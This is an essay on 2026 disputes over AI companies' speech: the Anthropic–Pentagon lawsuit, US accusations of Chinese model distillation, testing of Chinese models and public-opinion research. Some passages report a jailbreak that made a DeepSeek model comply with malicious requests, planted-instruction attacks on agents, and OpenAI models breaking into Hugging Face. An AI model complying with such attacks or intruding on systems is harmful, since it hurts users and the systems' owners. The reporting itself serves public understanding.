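*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to get a court to decide whether official pressure is unconstitutional. Two states and five social media users accused Biden administration officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of personal injury that lets someone sue. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show that a particular platform would probably restrict a particular plaintiff's posts because of a particular official. The platforms had begun removing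 such posts before much of the pressure, and had their own reasons to do so. The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Three dissenting justices thought one plaintiff had shown enough to sue, and warned that officials would learn from the ruling to coerce people more subtly.

An AI company that officials press to drop a warning could more easily prove injury, since the speech is its own. But it would have to sue a regulator, and perhaps a customer. Members of the public who never read the warning could hardly sue. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had also claimed a right to hear what other people would have posted, and the Court rejected that claim as far too broad unless the listener has a specific connection to the speaker.

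### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic sued over a dispute that began before Mythos Preview existed. Judge Rita Lin, who sits on a federal trial court in northern California, set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which was filed on August 27, 2026, and reported the next day.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some offensive cyber operations and intelligence work, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, and it had only the contract, not technical controls,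 to enforce these limits.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons that operate without human control and on surveillance. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. The dispute was therefore partly about how dangerous the model was and who should decide.

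They soon argued in public too. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against such uses in democracies. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Newspapers reported on the talks, citing unnamed sources, and Amodei and Michael complained in their emails about the "noise".

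On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei published his refusal on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

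More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban. On March 2, Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed it the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

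### What Judge Lin found about retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and Michael calling her decision "a disgrace". Five months later, when she had the government's internal records, she issued a final ruling.

A retaliation claim differs from the coercion claim in *Vullo* because the plaintiff complains of a punishment for speech rather than a threat meant to prevent it. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. If Anthropic showed all three, the government had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

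The government argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern. She cited *Vullo* to show that officials can't avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech.

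Lin judged motive mainly from what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Michael's memo was more damaging because it was supposed to be a technical assessment of risk. He wrote in it that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Anthropic's evidence and the government's own concession weakened the rest of the memo. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But it also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque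 AI model, so officials' distrust was what set the company apart.

The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin's order found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the press, although Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years. She thought the government was negotiating a deal in private while making a public example of the company. At the hearing, she had asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

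Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including its claim that the government had given it no fair chance to respond. She rejected a claim about the separation of powers and claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying from Anthropic.

### The case that the Pentagon was choosing a supplier

A military that buys a tool has good reason to want control over its use. If a supplier can forbid particular missions, commanders may have to interpret a contract in the middle of a war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. Hegseth's January rule applied to every AI contract, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A source quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *White House weighs reining in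 contractors’ control over how agencies use AI* said that a "democratically elected government" should decide on lawful uses, "not solely a company".

In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the disagreement was about who had the final say, but it also makes Anthropic's two exceptions look easier to accept.

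On September 25, four weeks after Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit accepted much of the government's case and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had brought this challenge separately because it concerned the Pentagon's use of a second supply chain law, and Congress sends disputes under that law straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court had refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war.

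| Question | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures did the case cover? | The president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under one law | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under another law |
| Who can be a supply chain risk under that law? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Anthropic had criticised it in public | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
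| What did the earlier years show? | The Pentagon had lived with the same limits without complaint | The Pentagon had lived with Anthropic's advocacy without retaliating |
| What about questions over Claude's use in an operation? | One executive had asked about it, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument from the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won the $200 million contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's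 January essay and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults said little about whether his decision was lawful, and that Hegseth's underlying complaint was about the contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not reach the speech question because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion at all.

Both judges relied on the same earlier years without conflict, but those years can't show whether the government acted against Anthropic for refusing the new contract clause or for its public criticism. The Pentagon demanded the clause in the autumn of 2025, the quarrel became public only a few months later, and Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a contract refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the government, because he demanded a signature and nothing in Lin's account of the meeting suggests that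 he demanded silence. The best evidence for Anthropic is Michael's memo, since an official who cared only about the clause had no need to list press coverage as a security risk.

The breadth of the measures also counts against the government. It could have solved a problem with a supplier by refusing to buy Claude, without banning Claude from the housing finance regulator or telling contractors to drop Anthropic from work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, so the Pentagon may have had a sound contractual reason for that step, and the wider measures may still have been punishment.

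The litigation was unfinished in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the court hearing that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. When FedScoop asked the Justice Department whether it would appeal against her August ruling, the department did not immediately say (*Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026).

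### What the administration says about AI risk

In September, as AI executives called for a slowdown, President Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, ABC News reported. His adviser David Sacks called the push for a slowdown fearmongering, though he had conceded in the spring that the Mythos cyber findings looked real.

The government had restricted two Anthropic models in June on security grounds. These statements can be reconciled with that decision if officials think AI can help hackers but doubt that it could escape human control. A company could still learn from the statements which of its warnings officials welcome. Warnings about cyberattacks support spending on defence and give officials something to do, whereas warnings about losing control of AI support regulation, which Trump has said is unnecessary.

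Officials may lawfully disparage a company's warning, even by calling it a hoax, and Trump attached no penalty to the remark. In February, he had threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help agencies phase out its products. That threat concerned the phase-out, not what Anthropic said. But an executive who remembers it may find the later insults more threatening, and the Supreme Court's test in *Vullo* allows for that by considering context.

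### Pressure without a demand

A company that knows how much business it could lose by angering officials may soften a warning without being asked. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

Here is how that might affect a launch announcement at another developer, with invented figures. Suppose a blunt sentence about military use would raise the chance of a similar ban from 1% to 3%, and a ban would cost the company $3 billion. The expected cost of the sentence is

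0.02 × $3 billion = $60 million

Few sentences are worth that much to a company, so a cautious executive would cut the sentence without anyone in government having to see the draft.

A government contract is the most obvious source of this pressure, because the government can decline to renew it without giving a reason. Export controls can work faster, as when the June restrictions took two models off the market in an evening. Access to officials is a subtler source, since a company whose staff help write the rules for reviewing models may postpone a critical report until the rules are finished, possibly just out of politeness.

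Rewards can have the same effect. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published and the government put into the court record, Amodei described much of the "OpenAI and DoW messaging" about that deal as "just straight up lies". He was accusing a company and a government department of misleading the public about the same subject. But he was an angry competitor, and Lin's account of the memo does not show that the two had agreed on what to say.

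A company's silence is hard to interpret because there are usually several reasons for it. In the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but no rival developer filed one in its own name. OpenAI and Google may have feared the administration, seen no reason to help a competitor, or preferred to let the technology industry's trade associations speak for them, as several did.

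Amodei's writing raises the same difficulty. His January essay discussed autonomous weapons and surveillance, but his September essay left them out of its list of the main risks. He may have avoided them because of the lawsuit, either on his lawyers' advice or to repair relations with the government. But the September essay was about slowing AI development, and loss of control was more relevant to that topic. Outsiders can't tell from the two essays which explanation is right, and insiders might not be certain either, since people rarely write down why they left something out.

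There is some evidence that the pressure did not work. Anthropic kept its two limits and issued stronger warnings about AI in September than in June. The government pointed out to Lin that the company "continues to speak freely". She replied that her injunction had been protecting the company.

Anthropic is also a poor guide to how other companies respond. Its emails with the Pentagon became public because it refused and then sued. A company that gave in at the first meeting would have had no reason to sue, and its emails would probably still be private.

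## Company and government claims about Chinese AI

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models. Four days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. By late April, the White House and the State Department were making much the same accusation as Anthropic. American AI companies and officials agree on China even while they fight over contracts and release restrictions.

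In March 2025, OpenAI was already describing the rivalry with China in political terms. Its proposals to the White House science office for a national AI plan contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" from a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The proposals opened with a quotation from one of Trump's orders and cited a speech by Vice President Vance. Lobbyists often repeat officials' words back to them, which makes it hard to tell later who took the language from whom.

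The accusation of copying is easier to trace. It concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of prompts to another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. American companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a competitor distills their models in breach of their terms of service, though Fortune (2026) questioned where to draw the line between theft and standard industry practice.

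### From company letters to a diplomatic cable

The Chinese developer DeepSeek startled investors in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that seemed to have cost very little to train. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, soon said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI was privately raising the same concern around then, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

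In a February 12, 2026, memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new methods to hide it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed eleven days later and gave much more detail. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. Some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

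These details are specific and hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders could not check which company was behind which account.

Congress then relied on the companies' evidence. On April 16 the House Select Committee on China announced a report on how China acquires AI technology (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to the committee about distillation, citing OpenAI's letter and a Google report in his footnotes. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against the companies responsible.

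On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo saying the government had information about "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no Chinese company. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named.

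Kratsios wrote about "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns", as quoted by Asia Times, and the same phrase appears in the diplomatic cable quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. One office almost certainly copied from the other, or both copied from a shared draft. Anthropic had used "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, but that is weaker evidence of borrowing because anyone who had read its post could have picked up the phrase.

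Kratsios did not say where his information came from. Anthropic had written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities", but the government may also have had its own intelligence. If the information came from the companies, the memo gave their claim an official source without adding evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, acknowledged that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

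None of this is evidence that Anthropic and the White House agreed on a message. They were opponents in court at the time, and each had its own reasons to accuse Chinese developers. But the memo promised that officials would share information about distillation with AI companies and work with them on defences, which would give both sides regular chances to compare planned statements. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the result as coordinated action by the US government and industry. That description fits the policy, but it does not establish whether anyone coordinated the public statements.

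### What the September advisory added

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which went further than the White House had. The agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the earlier three, and listed the American models that each had allegedly copied. They also newly claimed that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and that it was the "critical core" of these companies' work, not a supplement to it.

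The agencies based the second claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the Chinese companies found distillation useful, but not how much of their progress came from it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, had already addressed this question in April, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. She wrote that public information could not settle how much it helped.

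The agencies also made at least one mistake with dates. They wrote that DeepSeek had copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have been wrong only about the period. Still, release dates are among the few details in the advisory that an outsider can check.

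Anthropic's figures grew quickly over the year. In June it told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). In September it published higher figures, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The two sets of figures cover different periods, so their daily averages are easier to compare than their totals.

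| Company | Exchanges with Claude in 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

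In February, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, and more than 13 million to MiniMax. But DeepSeek came first in Anthropic's list and in many headlines, probably because more people had heard of it. By July, if Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek was sending more requests every day than Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek's whole earlier campaign. The July figure covers only two weeks, which may have been unusually busy.

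Distillation on the scale attributed to Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, could supply little of a model's basic knowledge but still matter a great deal later in training, when developers teach the model to reason and follow instructions. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text (an invented figure), the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3 in its first and longest stage. The later stage requires far fewer examples, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 for R1. Both Toner and the agencies may therefore be partly right.

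DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on ordinary web data and did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI's models. The web contains a lot of such text, so a model can pick up some of ChatGPT's traits without anyone intending to copy it. That cannot explain the thousands of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported, if Anthropic traced them correctly.

### What the government found when it tested Chinese models

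CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, provides the main American evidence on Chinese models that does not come from a competing company. It studies these models partly for political reasons, since Trump told it in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 to examine them for Communist Party talking points.

In its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI compared three of the company's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their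 tasks.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results support a narrower warning, that companies should not give these DeepSeek models access to sensitive systems without extra protection. Several objections apply to the broader one:

- American companies can add filters around a closed model, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Some of the safety gap may therefore come from openness and not from where the developer is based. Including gpt-oss, an open American model, only partly deals with this.
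- CAISI tested whether models repeated misleading Chinese government claims, and found that DeepSeek's did so more often. It did not run a matching test for misleading American claims, so the result can't show which models are more politically neutral overall.
- CAISI chose the benchmarks and works for a department that promotes American technology exports. It has published few comparable reports on American models, which mostly appear in its public work as the standard that Chinese models fall short of.

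CAISI's later findings were less one-sided. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged the model the most capable yet from China, though behind the leading American ones, and saw signs of "growing depth" in the Chinese industry. CAISI would probably have left out these favorable findings if its only aim had been to belittle Chinese AI.

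In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. A report from Stanford University had recently found that the gap had "effectively closed", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. These claims can be compatible. A lag in months measures how long ago the best American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now, and when models have nearly solved a test, an eight-month lag may amount to only a few points. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Politicians can cite the lag to reassure people or the closed gap to alarm them.

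None of these evaluations tests the distillation claim, because a model's scores don't show how its developer trained it. A developer could be eight months behind whether it copied its rivals or worked alone with fewer chips.

### What American companies gain

Anthropic openly stated one of its interests, its long-standing support for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Critics had taken DeepSeek's success as a sign that the limits did not work. Anthropic replied that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on copying American models, and that copying on this scale also needed advanced chips. It may be right, but under this argument hardly any outcome would count against the limits, since slow Chinese progress would be evidence that they worked, and fast progress would be evidence of copying and a reason to restrict chips further.

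The claim also helps American companies explain to investors why much cheaper rivals can come close to their products. It strengthens their case for an antitrust exemption to share information, and could lead to sanctions on competitors. The State Department's cable was also commercially useful to them, because its stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones, which in effect had American diplomats advising foreign customers against a rival's product.

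In its June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic linked the copying to its warnings about Mythos, telling senators that it would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber abilities sooner and would help the Chinese military, according to Lawfare. Reuters reported on the letter around June 25, while the government still had Anthropic's newest models under export controls, partly over suspected Chinese access. It suited Anthropic to appear as a victim of Chinese companies at that time, but the date also has an ordinary explanation, since the campaign described in the letter had ended only on June 5 and a Senate hearing was approaching.

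In February, Anthropic wrote that "no company can solve this alone". By October, it was reporting that its new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If those figures are right, one company had done much to solve the problem on its own service, which weakens the case for emergency measures.

On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The agencies had made the same charge three weeks earlier.

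Some American companies have reasons to disagree. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Sanctions could make that legally risky. Toner warned Congress that companies should not use protecting their secrets as an excuse to withhold information about risk. Accusations of Chinese theft make that excuse more persuasive, because any published detail might help a competitor in China.

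### How China controls what AI companies say

Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer users away from such subjects. Chinese developers have a legal reason to want this, because rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. To meet the technical standard for these assessments, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.

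China requires some testing of AI models before release, while in the United States such testing is officially voluntary. The Chinese tests cover ordinary dangers such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, but the main priority is political content. A Chinese model can pass them without anyone checking whether it could help a hacker take over a network.

The party also has influence inside companies, which must by law let its members organise there. Regulators can summon executives or delay a product with little explanation. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they had summoned him and halted the share listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. They cited changes in regulation, and Ant's lending business did carry risks, so the speech may not have been the only cause. Other executives could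 still conclude that criticising regulators in public might hurt their companies.

When Americans accused Chinese companies of distillation, most of the responses came from the Chinese government. Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about the State Department's cable, and in June Alibaba had not replied even to the Global Times, a state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). After the September advisory, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies facing sanctions often say nothing either, and the Chinese companies may have stayed quiet under orders or on their lawyers'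 advice.

Chinese developers have usually said less about the dangers of their models at release than Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 was almost entirely about how the model worked and how well it performed. The company added a safety evaluation to the peer-reviewed version, which Nature published in September 2025, and acknowledged in it that users could jailbreak the model. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Releasing a model openly gives a developer less reason to emphasize danger, because it can't use the danger to justify restricting access.

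The Chinese Communist Party allows alarming talk about AI. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on global AI governance which warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

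Officials and executives read Qiushi for signs of what the leadership thinks, so the essay probably made it safer for Chinese companies to discuss losing control of AI. Two months earlier, Trump had called such fears a hoax designed to help China, but the party would be unlikely to print a hoax meant for Americans in a journal for its own officials. But the essay also served Chinese diplomacy, since Beijing wants a larger role in writing international rules for AI. A single essay also does not show that the government will restrict its own developers.

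### Who can contradict the official account

American companies can oppose their government in public and sometimes win. Anthropic sued the administration, and a court ruled that officials had punished the company for its speech. In China, Jack Ma disappeared from public view for about three months after his 2020 speech, and Ant changed its business to suit the regulators. Chinese researchers can publish on AI safety and disagree about technical questions, but an executive who publicly rejected the Commerce Ministry's position on distillation would be taking a serious risk.

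Few Americans have both the evidence and a reason to dispute their government's claims about China, though they are free to do so. The companies that hold the records benefit from accusing Chinese developers of copying, both parties in Congress are receptive to the accusation, and the accused developers are abroad and mostly silent. Toner told senators at a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing" that it would be a mistake to assume China's progress rested solely on theft, but she had to cite Anthropic's figures for the scale of the copying.

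## Whether these messages change what the public believes

Evidence that a company and a government tried to steer public opinion, even by agreeing on every word of a warning, does not show that they succeeded. People may never have heard the warning, may not have believed it, or may already have thought the same.

Even dramatic news can fail to reach people. Most participants in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in mid-August had not heard that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though OpenAI had disclosed the break-in a few weeks earlier (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

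### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best evidence on whether messages change beliefs comes from experiments that show randomly chosen people different messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, a complaint Sarah Shoker later made about the September warnings.

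Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

Headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. These effects are modest, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

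Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that catastrophic headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased concern about those harms. In the second, readers thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the result narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

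The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and saw only five headlines, whereas a real campaign can last for months. Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who gave the warning. They studied individual readers, so their results don't show whether such warnings influence funding or regulators' priorities, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out. Shoker's complaint may be stronger there, because a committee that holds a hearing on one danger has less time for another, while a reader can worry about both.

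People can also believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would get the public involved in AI policy. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

### Whether the messenger matters

Engagious tested warnings from AI executives in focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in and reported "a sizable persuasive effect".

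That comparison is only suggestive. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, adding an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. Even if the break-in was what persuaded them, the public knew about it because OpenAI had disclosed it, so the more persuasive message also came partly from a company.

Participants who feared a catastrophe and those who didn't both supported the six regulations that Engagious described to them. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that a warning about catastrophe has worked.

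A proper test would hold the warning constant and change only the source. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes such an experiment from April 2026. Each of 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. They rated their trust in AI and in science before and after. The description includes no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between two sources, of around 0.4 standard deviations. Its results might also not apply to Americans, who may differ from Chinese adults in how much they trust their government and companies.

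In two online experiments with 599 people in China, participants trusted disaster warnings from the government more than those from an AI, and trusted warnings most when the two agreed (*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*). If people respond the same way when a company and a government agree that a model is dangerous, the government's confirmation could persuade them even when its information came from the company.

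### How much AI news comes from companies

Companies can also influence readers indirectly, through the journalists who rely on them. In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in the articles came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. After ChatGPT came out, Roe and Perkins studied British headlines about AI. Hoes and Gilardi cite that 2023 paper as evidence that alarmist coverage often discusses existential risk. But a study of headlines can't show which sources the reporters relied on.

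Repeating the 2018 count for the events of 2026 would probably understate the companies' influence. A researcher who classified sources by employer would count Michael Kratsios as a government source on Mythos, although he was citing companies' disclosures. To avoid this, the researcher would have to trace each claim to whoever first had the evidence, which is often impossible when sources are anonymous.

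### Polls before and after the events of 2026

Polls are the main evidence of what people believe outside experiments, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run figures on AI are rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. Two American pollsters did repeat questions in 2026.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports interviews with the same 1,241 people in February or March and again between June 16 and July 19. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the first restrictions on its models came between the two rounds. The other comparison uses two Quinnipiac University polls, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first surveyed 1,397 adults in March. Quinnipiac published the second on September 30, after the executives' calls for a slowdown.

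| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9% (February–March) | 39.5% (June–July) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65.4% (February–March) | 67.9% (June–July) |
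| I oppose new data centres in my area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 48.9% (February–March) | 60.6% (June–July) |

General pessimism about AI hardly changed. Annenberg's survey could detect a large shift in opinion, since it recorded one on data centres, which the warnings were not about. But it had no questions about cyberattacks or human survival, so people may have become more worried about those without becoming more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

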